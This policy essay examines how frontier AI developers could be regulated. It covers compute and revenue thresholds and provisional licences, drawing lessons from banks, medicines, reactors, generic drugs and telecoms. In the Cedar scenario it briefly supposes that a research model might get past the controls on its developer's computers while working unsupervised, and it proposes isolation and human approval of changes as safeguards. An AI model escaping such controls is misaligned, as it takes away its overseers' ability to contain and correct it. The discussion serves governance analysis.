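After about 15 months, a developer could match the original model without crossing even the European threshold. The exact rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain, and it may not hold for every ability. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, matching the model after two years would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations, four times as many as in the table but only a ninth of the American threshold.

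Some leading models are already below that threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high, so a regulator would need the developer's records to know whether a model was below the threshold.

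This is a serious problem for the July bill. Both higher tiers cover only companies that count as frontier developers, so a company that kept every training run below 10^26 would have no duties, even with $20 billion in revenue. Anthropic would presumably still count because of its other models. But it wouldn't have to publish a report when it released a Claude model below that threshold, and an emergency order aimed at frontier models would not cover that model.

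A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that a regulator would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. The forecast for 10^26 may be too high if other developers have also learned to get more from less compute.

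There are arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold, depending on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is that a model can do something no earlier model could, the threshold should rise with the frontier, since by 2028 police and security teams may have defences against everything the models of 2026 could do. But a model that can help somebody make a pathogen stays dangerous when better models exist, so the threshold for that danger should fall as such models get cheaper to train. Governments worry about both dangers, and a single fixed threshold can't address both for long.

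Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would include every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Entrants would benefit, because a company well behind the leaders would be exempt automatically. But the leaders could free an old model from regulation by training a bigger one, and a developer might not know how large its rivals' runs were.

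### What bank size thresholds did

Banking has a much longer history of rules that get stricter above a threshold. In the late 19th century, the founders of an American national bank needed at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, and $100,000 in a town of 6,000 to 50,000. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) compares towns that grew past 6,000 people, according to the census, with similar towns that did not. The capital needed to open a bank doubled in the towns that passed 6,000, but banks already open there didn't have to raise any more.

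Where starting a bank stayed cheap, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risks and were more likely to fail. Established banks may have added to that risk, since they may lend more boldly when they expect competition. Lighter duties for small AI developers could similarly bring better and cheaper models, but could also push a leading developer that feared an exempt rival to cut its own testing short.

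The comparison understates the danger in one way. A failed town bank mainly hurt its owners and depositors, but a model that helps with a cyberattack can hurt people who have no dealings with its developer.

Companies also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rules for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and stricter ones for those above $50 billion. Banks that crossed the lower threshold faced a cap on debit card fees, which roughly halved the average fee large banks had earned per payment. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018) that banks just below the thresholds slowed their growth after the law passed.

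AI companies probably wouldn't hold back their sales to avoid the FRONTIER Act's top tier. If continuous assessment cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with $1.7 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.6 percent of that revenue on it. Developers would give up much less by staying below the compute line. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut it to 9.9 × 10^25, and at the sixfold rate, about three weeks of improvement in methods would make up the difference. Under a licensing law, those three weeks might save it a wait of many months.

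Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known warning about lighter rules. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold, which his bank was approaching. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, letting the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply to banks above $100 billion. The bank then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It was still too small for the strictest rules when it failed in March 2023, but within days the government guaranteed all its deposits because it feared wider panic.

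Lighter rules were only part of the cause. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that it would have been about 17 percent short in February 2023, and that shortfall might have forced it to act sooner. But customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and tried to take out another $100 billion the next morning, more than the requirement would have covered. The review also blamed the bank's managers, as well as supervisors who found problems but didn't make the bank fix them.

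The bank's growth may be the more useful lesson for AI. The bank nearly tripled in size in two years, while rules for larger banks came with long transition periods. An AI developer can go from obscurity to the frontier in less than two years, so a threshold with a long grace period could leave the developer under small-company rules during the months when stricter rules matter most.

### Regulating companies or models

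Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that regulation should start with the company, using a trigger such as a very large AI research budget, because many of the dangers depend on how a company works. Poor security, for example, puts every model on its computers at risk, including unfinished ones. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

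Kaplan's figures strengthen this argument. Although most of the 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use much of it for experiments, which don't count toward a limit on a single training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research computing budget on work other than the final training of released models. A company can shrink one run to avoid a threshold, but it can't easily cut its whole research budget without falling behind.

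The case for regulating models is that a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it. If Birch and Elm release models with the same ability to attack a power grid, the danger is the same whichever company has the larger budget. This is even clearer with open weights, because the developer's size makes no difference once people have downloaded the model. Exempting Elm would also be unfair to Birch, which would have to pay for tests that its rival could skip.

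A licensing law could use a company's spending to decide whether it needs a developer licence, and a model's capabilities to decide whether the model needs approval. The company's size should affect the fee and the amount of paperwork, but not the standard for a dangerous model. A small company would still have to pass the same test and could lose months waiting for it, so a provisional licence might help.

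### A small, efficient and dangerous laboratory

Elm is the hardest case for this arrangement. It has 30 employees and sells software to drug companies. A year after its first model, better methods let it train an equally capable one with about 7 × 10^24 operations, for less than $6 million. Elm added a lot of biology to the training data, so the new model is unusually good at designing viruses. Elm's staff mean no harm and haven't tested for this ability.

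The model is below every compute threshold in the table of state and European laws, and Elm is far below every revenue and spending threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would require nothing from Elm, and the Commerce Secretary couldn't use the bill's emergency power against the model. The European Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk, but would first have to find out what the model could do.

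President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI partly addressed this problem by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The lower threshold would still not have covered Elm's model if most of that model's training data was ordinary text. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

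A cheap first test would have a better chance of catching it. Every developer offering a general-purpose model above, say, 10^24 operations could send the regulator a short notice and run a free government test for the most dangerous abilities. Most would hear nothing more, but a worrying result would lead to a full examination, with the regulator paying most of the cost for a company of Elm's size. The emergency power should cover any model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, however little compute went into it.

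The test would sometimes be wrong. If 300 models took it each year and 2 percent gave worrying results by accident, six harmless models would face a full examination. Some of their developers would be start-ups with no other product to sell. A test lenient enough to spare all six might also pass Elm's model. Developers would also learn what the test contained, so the regulator would have to keep changing it.

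The threshold for this first test would become outdated like the others. At the sixfold rate, Elm could match its new model with about 10^24 operations a year later and with a sixth of that the year after. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold for a while, but eventually it would have to require notices from university groups and hobbyists, many of whom would never have heard of the rule. By then a government would probably get more protection from other controls, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA, than from any threshold for AI developers.

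## Provisional licences for new developers

A provisional licence postpones some requirements for a new developer, whereas a threshold exemption removes them for as long as the developer stays below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act's tiers, Cedar, the invented laboratory that has spent $2 billion and has no revenue, could operate indefinitely without an outside auditor. A provisional licence might give Cedar a year to hire one, but would restrict what it could do in the meantime.

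The case for a provisional licence is that new companies can struggle to raise the money they need to qualify for a full one. Investors hesitate to pay for staff and systems until a company has its full licence, but the regulator won't grant that licence until the staff and systems are in place. An incumbent can pay for them out of its sales.

### How a new British bank starts

Since 2013, British regulators have offered new banks a way round this, through an optional stage that the Bank of England calls mobilisation. The applicant must first have a complete business plan, a few senior people and enough money for the stage. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, then authorises it. The new bank appears on the public register and can show investors that it has a licence, but it may hold no more than £50,000 in deposits across all its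 customers.

| | To enter mobilisation | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Complete | Complete |
| Capital | Enough for a restricted bank | Enough for a fully operating bank |
| Senior staff | Chair, chief executive and one other executive | All key managers, and normally two independent directors |
| IT systems | An outline of how to build and test them | Complete |
| Policies and procedures | Not required | Complete |

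The bank has 12 months to finish. It must apply to have the limit lifted at least three months before that period ends, so it has about nine months to build. It sends the regulators its board papers every month, and it can't spend the money it holds as required capital on computers or recruitment. If it runs out of time, the PRA may take away its authorisation, though extensions are possible when the delay is outside the bank's control.

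The deposit limit makes it safe to let a new bank meet the remaining requirements later. If the bank fails during mobilisation with its computer systems half-built, its depositors can lose at most £50,000 in total.

According to the PRA's *New Bank Start-up Unit Seminar* (2019), companies that used mobilisation had spent eight months in it on average. But they typically spent 12 to 24 months in discussions with the regulators before applying, and the application could take up to another year. Mobilisation therefore helps with the last part of a long wait. An AI developer that spent two years in preliminary talks would probably have to abandon the model it had come to discuss.

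### How many new banks survived and grew

The Bank of England's *New banks authorised since 2013* lists 40 new British banks as of 1 November 2026, excluding branches and subsidiaries of foreign banks. Of the 40, 28 are still authorised. The list doesn't show which banks used mobilisation, but Out-Law reports that three of the first five did.

Some of the 12 never served the public. Bank North, a lender to small businesses, received its restricted licence in 2021, could not raise the money to complete the stage, and gave up the following year. Tandem lost a major investor in 2017 and surrendered its licence, but regained one by buying Harrods Bank. A restricted licence may help a company find investors but does not guarantee funding.

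The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, tried to measure the effect of the 2013 reforms. Its *Technical Annex to Evaluation Paper 18/3* (2018) compared the number of new banks in Britain with the number in 26 other EU countries, before and after the reforms. On its most cautious estimate, Britain gained about ten extra banks in four years. That figure treats a regression coefficient of 0.67 as 0.67 more banks a quarter, but in the type of regression the FCA used, such a coefficient normally describes a proportional change. That would mean the rate of entry nearly doubled (*e*^0.67 is about 1.95). Either way, the estimate covers all the reforms together, including a cut in the minimum starting capital for small, simple banks from £5 million to £1 million, which may have mattered as much as mobilisation.

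The new banks made less difference to the market. The FCA's *An evaluation of reducing barriers to entry into the UK banking sector* found no substantial change in concentration by 2018, and no sign that established banks had responded with much better rates. Borrowers who took mortgages from the new banks saved about £3 million in total interest in the first year of their loans, which is very little for a market that size.

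Eight years later, the banks disagree about how much has changed. Barclays' *CMA strategic review of markets remedies* (2026) calls the market "entirely different" and reports that 61 percent of people with a current account now have more than one. Monzo's *Response to CMA strategic review of markets remedies consultation* counters, in effect, that people still keep their main account with the big four. Monzo is itself a successful entrant, which went through mobilisation in 2016 and 2017 and now has over 14 million customers. Both banks are interested parties, since Barclays wants the competition authority to lift obligations on large banks and Monzo wants most of them kept.

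The deposit figures support Monzo. Press Association's *High street banks lost £100bn in customer savings to rivals since 2019* reports KPMG's estimate that traditional banks' share of deposits fell from 84 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2024. At that rate, the share would take 71 years to halve.

New applicants have also become scarce. Woods (2026), in *Sam Woods Letter to Gareth Thomas MP*, reported one firm in mobilisation in January, 37 in preliminary talks and no formal applications. The one firm was presumably Revolut, which was in mobilisation at the time. Revolut was an unusual entrant because it already had millions of British customers through a company that was not a bank. It announced its restricted licence in July 2024 (Revolut, 2024) and the end of the restrictions in March 2026 (Revolut, 2026), nearly 20 months after the stage began. The £50,000 limit hardly hurt it because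 its customers stayed with the other company. A start-up with no other business would have found the wait harder.

### When an entrant is desperate to leave

The Bank of London entered mobilisation in October 2021. It needed £38 million of capital to leave: £19 million to meet the ordinary requirement, a £2.1 million buffer, and £16.9 million to cover the losses it expected in its first year of full operation. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2026), it left in February 2023 after a senior manager assured the regulator that the bank had the capital.

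In fact, most of the last £21.5 million arrived weeks later. The bank's evidence had included a statement of its lawyers' client account, which it described as a bank statement, and a second statement that turned out to be forged. The PRA judged that the misconduct deserved a fine of £12 million, but reduced it to £2 million because the bank and its parent company could not afford more.

One case of dishonesty doesn't discredit the scheme, and new owners have since put more money into the bank. But a company near the end of a provisional licence may lose everything if it admits to a problem, and may have too little money for a fine to deter it. So the regulator should check the important criteria itself. In AI, that would mean testing the developer's model for dangerous abilities, not just reading the developer's own test report.

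The British government now wants something similar for other financial companies, such as consumer lenders. Under HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025), a company could operate for up to 18 months with limits on the amount and kind of business it did. It would have to show at the start that it could close down in an orderly way. If it had no full licence by the end, its permission would expire, unless it had applied in good time and the regulator was late in deciding. The scheme needs an Act of Parliament.

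The FCA would decide which products qualify, but the Treasury doesn't expect it to accept products that can harm customers long after the provisional period, such as pension advice. The nearest equivalent in AI is publishing a model's weights, which will still be in circulation after the licence expires.

### Closer supervision for new American banks

A new American bank can take deposits as soon as it opens, without a limit like Britain's. Regulators instead examine it more often in its first years and expect it to hold more capital. In 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) lengthened this period from three years to seven for the state banks it supervises. The FDIC (2016) explained that a high proportion of troubled banks were new, and that several new banks had failed in 2008 and 2009.

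In April 2016 the FDIC cut the probation period for new banks back to three years. Its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said in a speech that applications had fallen "to a trickle" (American Banker, *FDIC to slash probation time for new banks*). Small banks had lobbied for the change, and their trade association, ICBA (2016), welcomed it. But openings stayed far below their old level, which fits Adams and Gramlich's finding that most of the fall would have happened without any new rules.

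Seven years of extra supervision was still an odd way to treat new banks, since established banks had also failed in large numbers. A bank that opened in 2009 would have been under extra supervision until 2016 even if it did nothing wrong. An AI developer might release a dozen models in seven years, and after the first few the regulator would know it as well as it knows any incumbent.

### Medicines approved on early evidence

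Drug regulators use provisional approval for a different purpose, to get promising medicines to seriously ill patients sooner. A company may sell a drug on incomplete evidence as long as it finishes the research afterwards. Established companies can use this route as well as new ones, but it has existed long enough to show what happens when provisional approval allows almost unlimited sales.

In the European Union, a conditional authorisation for a medicine lasts one year, and the company can renew it. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years of the scheme, from 2006 to 2016, in which 30 medicines received a conditional authorisation. By the end of that period, 11 had moved to a full authorisation, after an average of four years. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and the other 17 were still conditional. The authorities had not revoked any.

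Some medicines stay conditional for much longer than four years. Translarna, a treatment for a form of muscular dystrophy, received its conditional authorisation in 2014. Later trials failed to confirm that it worked, and in 2023 the European Medicines Agency recommended against another renewal. Families who believed the drug was helping their children campaigned to keep it, and the European Commission sent the recommendation back for further review. The authorisation finally ended in March 2025, after more than ten years of one-year permissions.

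The United States has had a similar route, accelerated approval, since 1992. The FDA can approve a drug because it changes something that probably predicts a benefit, such as the size of a tumour, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to see whether patients live longer or feel better. Unlike the European version, the approval has no end date, so it lasts until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

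Many of the trials run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval, and 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its planned completion date. A trial can be late through no fault of the company, for example because patients won't join a study in which they might not get a drug they can already buy. But the company also has little reason to hurry, since a bad result could end the drug's sales.

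Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, shows how long it can take to withdraw a drug. The FDA approved it in 2011. Results from a large trial, reported in 2019, showed that it didn't work, but the company fought the FDA's attempt to withdraw it, and it stayed on the market until April 2023. A few months earlier, Congress had changed the law to let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and to give it a quicker procedure for withdrawal.

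Regulators sometimes convert a provisional approval to a full one without the expected confirmatory evidence. A 2024 study of cancer drugs with accelerated approval, by Ian Liu and colleagues, included 46 uses with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of them to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still provisional. Only 20 had shown a benefit to patients' survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine conversions rested on weaker evidence.

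The main difficulty in designing a provisional licence is that limits tight enough to push an entrant to complete the requirements may leave it without enough income to do so, while limits loose enough for it to support itself remove the pressure to finish. A bank limited to £50,000 of deposits urgently needs to complete the requirements, whereas a drug company that already sells to everyone who needs its product can take its time.

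### Building a reactor in steps

Nuclear regulators give permission in stages. Under the older of the two main American procedures, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it loads the fuel. It can get the construction permit with a preliminary design and complete the details while it builds. A company can also ask the NRC to approve a standard design before it has a site or a customer.

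NuScale, which designs small reactors, took the second route. It applied for certification at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The company said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application, though it would have had to do much of that engineering anyway. Ten months after certification, its first project, for a group of towns in the western United States, was cancelled because the expected price of the electricity had risen too much. By then NuScale had moved on to a more powerful version of the reactor, which the NRC approved in May 2025 after a review of less than two and a half years.

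Kairos Power started with a smaller project, a test reactor in Tennessee called Hermes that produces heat but no electricity. It applied for a construction permit in 2021 and got it in December 2023. A permit for a second plant of much the same design took only 16 months. TerraPower went straight to a commercial plant in Wyoming. It applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC's staff finished the safety review in December 2025. The government also agreed to pay up to $303 million towards Hermes and up to about $2 billion towards TerraPower's plant, which is help that few entrants can count on.

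Reviews may get quicker, since an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. But a faster first approval isn't much use if the final one remains uncertain. The Shoreham plant on Long Island got its construction permit in 1973 and cost roughly $6 billion. In 1985 it received permission to run at up to 5 percent power for testing. But local officials believed that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had never operated commercially.

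Shoreham's neighbours may have been right that the roads could not handle an evacuation. The procedure was flawed because it left that question open until after the owner had built the plant, though the answer depended on the site. Staged licensing helps investors only if the regulator settles each question as early as it can.

Nuclear power also has an example of a long-lasting provisional licence. American regulators used to give new reactors a provisional operating licence before the full one. Oyster Creek in New Jersey received its provisional licence in 1969 and its full licence in 1991, and it generated electricity for most of the 22 years in between.

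### A provisional licence for AI

The £50,000 deposit limit restricts how much of its customers' savings a new bank can lose. A cap on users doesn't limit the harm from an AI model in the same way, because even with 50 users, one of them can use the model to help make a pathogen. Regulators issuing provisional AI licences therefore have to decide which requirements developers can meet later and which they must meet from the start.

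| Requirement | Before the provisional licence takes effect | Before the full licence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The regulator tests each model before anyone outside the company uses it | The same |
| Protection of model weights | Outside testers try to steal them and fail | Testers try again |
| Emergency response | A tested way to switch the model off | A team on call at all hours |
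| Safety staff | One senior person who can stop a training run | A complete team |
| Outside audit | A signed contract | A finished audit with its faults corrected |
| Written procedures | An outline | Complete |

A cap on customers would still be useful, because a young company with a small safety team can watch 200 customers more carefully than two million. A small group of customers would also be easier to move elsewhere if the company failed. The developer should serve only organisations whose identity it has checked, and it shouldn't publish the model's weights or let customers retrain the model while its licence is provisional.

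The cap on customers must be high enough to sustain a business. If 200 organisations paid an average of $100,000 a year, the developer would earn $20 million, about a quarter of the illustrative $83 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. With patient investors it could survive on that for a while, but it could not catch up with its competitors. The regulator could raise the cap to 2,000 customers after six months without a serious fault, which would allow revenue of up to $200 million a year at the same average payment. This would reward progress in stages, whereas British banks have to wait for all their restrictions to be lifted at once.

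A provisional licence might last 12 months, and the developer would have to apply for a full one by month eight. The provisional licence should state the criteria from the start, so that the regulator can't add new ones near the deadline unless a new danger justifies them. If the regulator is late, the developer should keep its permission and any cap increase it has already earned. If the developer is late, it could get one six-month extension, after which it would have to stop training frontier models and give its customers three months to leave. The firm end date is meant to avoid another Translarna, though a government would be tempted to make an exception for a promising national company it had come to like.

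Provisional licences should be open only to companies that have no full licence and are not subsidiaries of a company that has one. Otherwise an incumbent could send its riskier projects through the easier route.

The regulator would benefit too. Carpenter's work on medicines suggests that regulators are slow with unfamiliar firms because they know less about them. A year of monthly reports and test results would give the regulator a record of the developer before it decided on a full licence. That benefit would be lost if the provisional licence took a year to get, so the regulator should have a short deadline for granting it, perhaps 60 days.

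### A laboratory that is dangerous before it sells anything

Now suppose Cedar applies. It plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and use it to automate its own AI research. It has no customers and doesn't want any, so a cap on customers would not restrict it, and it would never need a licence that covered only release. A thief could still steal the weights the day training ends, or sooner. The model might also do harm inside the company, for example by getting past the controls on Cedar's computers while working unsupervised.

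Cedar's provisional licence would have to begin before training and proceed in steps, as a reactor's does. Cedar could start the run once the regulator had approved its security. The regulator would then test saved copies of the model after 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and again at the end. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, the run would cost about $250 million, or $2.8 million a day if it lasted 90 days. Stopping for a week at each of the first two tests would add nearly $40 million. Training should therefore continue during the tests and stop only if a copy fails. The regulator would have to allow for the model's improvement in the meantime.

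Limits on internal use would replace the limits on customers. At first the model could run only on isolated machines, and a person would have to approve any change it proposed to Cedar's training code or security systems. Cedar could ask to have these limits relaxed as evidence accumulated, much as a reactor runs at low power before full power. The limits would slow Cedar's research, which is its only product. A fully licensed competitor doing the same dangerous work should face the same limits, or the provisional licence would hold Cedar back for being new.

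The end date is also weaker for Cedar than for a bank, because a bank that loses its licence has to return its deposits, but Cedar would still have its model weights. The licence would need to specify in advance whether Cedar must delete the weights or hand them to a guarded facility, and Cedar would have to set aside money to do so.

Most of the requirements that address Cedar's dangers are in the middle column of the table, which lists what it must do before it starts. With a provisional licence, it could postpone its audit, some hiring and a good deal of paperwork, which might save it a few months and a few million dollars out of a budget of billions. The licence would help a company with a weaker model and paying customers much more, because most of that company's unfinished work can safely wait.

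## Letting entrants use what incumbents have built

A provisional licence gives a new developer more time to meet the requirements, while abbreviated approval reduces the work needed to meet them. American drug regulation has offered abbreviated approval for 40 years. Telecoms regulators have also helped newcomers by requiring incumbents to connect them to existing networks and by reserving licences for them.

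### How a generic drug gets approved

Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy an American drug usually had to prove again that it was safe and effective, even if the copy was chemically identical. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act*, observers blamed this expense for the lack of generics for important drugs whose patents had expired. In 1984, a court also ruled that running the tests needed for approval was itself patent infringement, so a generic maker couldn't begin testing until the patent ended.

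The Hatch-Waxman Act, which Congress passed later that year, removed both obstacles. A generic maker can now test its copy while the patent is in force. It has to show that the copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original (pharmaceutical equivalence) and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent (bioequivalence). For everything else, it relies on the FDA's earlier decision about the original, without needing to see the original company's trial data.

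The usual test of bioequivalence is a small trial that measures the drug in volunteers' blood. The FDA normally wants the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original to lie between 80 and 125 percent. Suppose volunteers absorb, on average, 96 percent as much of the drug from the copy as from the original. The copy passes if the interval runs from 90 to 102 percent, but fails if it runs from 78 to 118 percent, as it might if the trial had too few volunteers.

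Developing a generic drug typically costs $2 million to $10 million and takes two to three years, according to Monge and Thai's *Competition in the U.S. Therapeutic Biologics Market* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025) reports that estimates of the cost of developing a new drug range from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars.

### What the original maker and the first challenger get

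In return, the original companies got temporary protection from competition and longer patents. The FDA can't accept an application for a generic until five years after it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, or four years if the applicant challenges a patent. A company that runs new trials to win approval for a new use gets three years of protection for that use. Within the limits described earlier, the Act allows a patent to be extended by half the time spent on human trials plus all the time the FDA spent on its review. A drug with four years of trials and two of review gets four extra years.

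A generic applicant must address every patent that the original company has listed with the FDA, either by waiting for it to expire or by arguing that it is invalid or doesn't cover the copy. If the applicant argues, the patent holder has 45 days to sue. A lawsuit stops the FDA from approving the generic for up to 30 months unless the challenger wins sooner, and the patent holder doesn't have to show a judge that it is likely to win.

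Challenging a patent is expensive, and a victory helps every other generic maker too. To encourage challenges, the Act gives the first challenger 180 days on the market before the FDA can approve later challengers' versions. The original company can make this reward less valuable by selling its own drug as a generic during that period.

The two companies may also prefer to share the monopoly's profits. Suppose a drug earns its maker $500 million a year without competition. With a generic on sale, the original earns $150 million and the generic $100 million. If the maker pays the challenger $150 million a year to stay off the market, it keeps $350 million, and both companies are better off at patients' expense. Since 2003 drug companies have had to report such settlements to the antitrust authorities, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the payments can violate antitrust law.

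### How quickly sales move to generics

Brand-name drugs face no generic competition for about 14 years on average, but they lose most of their market soon after a generic arrives. Grabowski and colleagues found that a year after generic entry, the brand had 23 percent of units sold, or 18 percent for drugs with higher sales. By the formula used earlier for telephone companies, a fall from 100 to 23 percent in a year is a half-life of less than six months, whereas AT&T's share of long-distance revenue took 13 years to halve.

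Sales move quickly to generics in large part because pharmacists can usually substitute them without asking the doctor, so patients don't have to choose a new supplier. Sales move more slowly where substitution is harder. *Factors Associated With Generic Drug Uptake in the United States* (2021) examined insurance claims for 227 drugs and found that, in their first year, generics made up 70 percent of claims for drugs taken by mouth but only 39 percent for injected drugs.

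The number of generics also matters. Hediger, Locher and Vokinger (2025), in *Generic competition and price developments in the USA, Germany and Switzerland (2007–2023)*, found that in the United States, generics had half the market on average with one on sale and 90 percent with five. In Germany, it took nine to reach 90 percent. In Switzerland, generics never reached that share, and it took four to pass half. German pharmacists must generally supply the cheaper version unless the doctor objects, while Switzerland has no rule that strict. Entry alone therefore doesn't determine how much an incumbent loses.

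The list prices of original drugs in the United States rose slightly as generics arrived, so the companies apparently kept prices high for the customers who stayed. The savings came from patients who switched to generics.

### Why copies of biologics take longer

Biologics come from living cells, and nobody can copy one exactly, so a competitor makes a biosimilar, which must be highly similar to the original with no clinically meaningful difference. Congress created an abbreviated approval route for biosimilars in 2010. A company can apply four years after the original's approval, but the FDA can't approve the biosimilar until 12 years have passed.

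| | Generics | Biosimilars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical development cost | $2–10 million | $100–300 million |
| Development time | 2–3 years | 7–9 years |
| Market share after one year | About 75% | At most 40% |
| Market share after three years | About 90% | 52% on average, from under 15% to 80% |

The figures are from Monge and Thai, who also found that only 12 of the 62 American biologics without patent protection had a biosimilar on sale. The higher cost limits entry to the most profitable drugs. By June 2026 the FDA had approved 96 biosimilars. Pearce IP's *Samsung Bioepis Publishes Q3/2026 US Biosimilar Market Report* (2026) shows that these covered just 21 molecules and that companies had launched only 71 of the 96.

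The FDA now thinks it asked for too much testing. In October 2025 it proposed to drop many of the trials that compare how well a biosimilar and the original work in patients. These trials take one to three years and cost $24 million on average, yet they generally detect differences less well than laboratory analysis. In March 2026 the FDA proposed cutting some of the studies of how the body absorbs and removes the drug, which it expected to save up to about $20 million. It also proposed to accept more comparisons with versions of the original sold abroad. A company that saved the full amount on both kinds of study would spend about $44 million less, which is 15 percent of the highest cost in the table and 44 percent of the lowest.

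That should bring in some new competitors, but they face obstacles besides approval. Axios' *FDA looks to boost biosimilars to lower drug costs* (2026) reports that insurers' lists of preferred drugs and doctors' reluctance to switch patients have also held biosimilars back. Doran, Mortimer and Jarosz (2026), in *FDA's Biosimilarity Guidance Holds Uncertain Implications*, cite a survey in which 84 percent of specialists did not want stable patients to switch for non-medical reasons. They add that some doctors may trust biosimilars even less if companies run fewer trials.

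Biosimilars' market share varies widely by drug. Biosimilars of cancer drugs, eye disease drugs and one drug that boosts white blood cells averaged 81 percent of their markets after five years, according to AJMC (2025). A group that included immune-system drugs and insulin averaged 26 percent. But biosimilars of ustekinumab, an immune-system drug, had 42 percent by early 2026, about a year after the first one launched. Biosimilars can also lose market share. When one company paused its biosimilar of the eye drug ranibizumab, the original's share rose to 90 percent, according to a late 2025 report by Samsung Bioepis, itself a biosimilar maker.

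### Connecting to the incumbent's network

A telephone company with 1,000 customers has little to offer if those customers can call only one another. An interconnection duty requires the incumbent to carry calls to and from its rivals' customers. Some countries have gone further and required incumbents to rent out parts of their networks. The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 imposed both duties, with rents based on cost. By the end of 2004, newcomers served nearly a fifth of local lines.

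Many of those newcomers owned no lines. In 2004 a court struck down some of the rental rules, and the FCC then phased out the cheapest form of rental. AT&T and MCI, which had both used it to sell local service, stopped seeking new household customers. In 2005 they agreed to sell themselves to SBC and Verizon, two of the regional companies that owned the lines. Competitors that depend on a rule can disappear when it is removed, though the incumbents may have been right that cheap rental discouraged everyone from building networks.

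AI models don't need this kind of connection. A hospital can open an account with a second developer without the first one's help, and its staff can use both models. Companies do depend on a developer when their products run on its model. Besanson proposes four duties to protect these companies: equal service quality, disclosure of how AI assistants choose which services to send users to, non-discriminatory terms, and openness about who can use restricted models.

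Besanson's model also implies that price controls can give a developer a reason to degrade the service it sells to competitors. Suppose a developer could win $10 million from a competitor by slowing that competitor's service, but would lose $12 million in fees, so it has no reason to slow it. If a regulator halves the fee, the developer loses only about $6 million, and slowing the service becomes profitable. A rule that lowers the price of access therefore also needs a rule on quality.

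The closest equivalent to renting BT's lines would be for a rival developer to train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. Leading developers' terms generally forbid this. A legal right to do it would help newcomers catch up cheaply, but it would leave less reason to pay for the original model. It could also pass a dangerous ability to a company that hadn't copied the safeguards.

### Licences reserved for newcomers

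Governments can only issue so many licences for the same frequencies, so several have kept some back for companies without a mobile network.

| Sale | What newcomers could get | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US C-block, 1996 | A whole band, for smaller companies only | $10.2 billion in total | Several of the largest winners went bankrupt |
| UK 3G, 2000 | One of five licences | £4.4 billion | Launched as Three in 2003; merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025 |
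| Canada, 2008 | 40 of 105 MHz | C$442 million for Wind; C$555 million for Vidéotron | Wind changed owners twice; Vidéotron still competes |
| France, 2009 | A fourth 3G licence | €240 million | Free Mobile launched in 2012 and stayed independent |

Britain had four mobile operators and offered five licences, one of them reserved for a newcomer, so at least one newcomer was certain to win. Nine newcomers bid in the auction. The reserved licence cost about a quarter less than Vodafone's, which covered a similar amount of spectrum. It also came with a right to use an incumbent's older network where the newcomer had not yet built its own. That same summer, the Netherlands offered five licences in a market with five incumbents and reserved none, and the incumbents won them all.

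The American auction shows how a government can harm the companies it wants to help. It let winners put down 10 percent and pay the rest over ten years, so they could bid more money than they had. They bid more than twice as much per person covered as large companies had recently paid for similar licences. One winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC took back NextWave's licences and resold them, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had barred it from taking them back. Much of the spectrum stood idle for years. NextWave then sold out to Cingular and Verizon, two of the largest operators.

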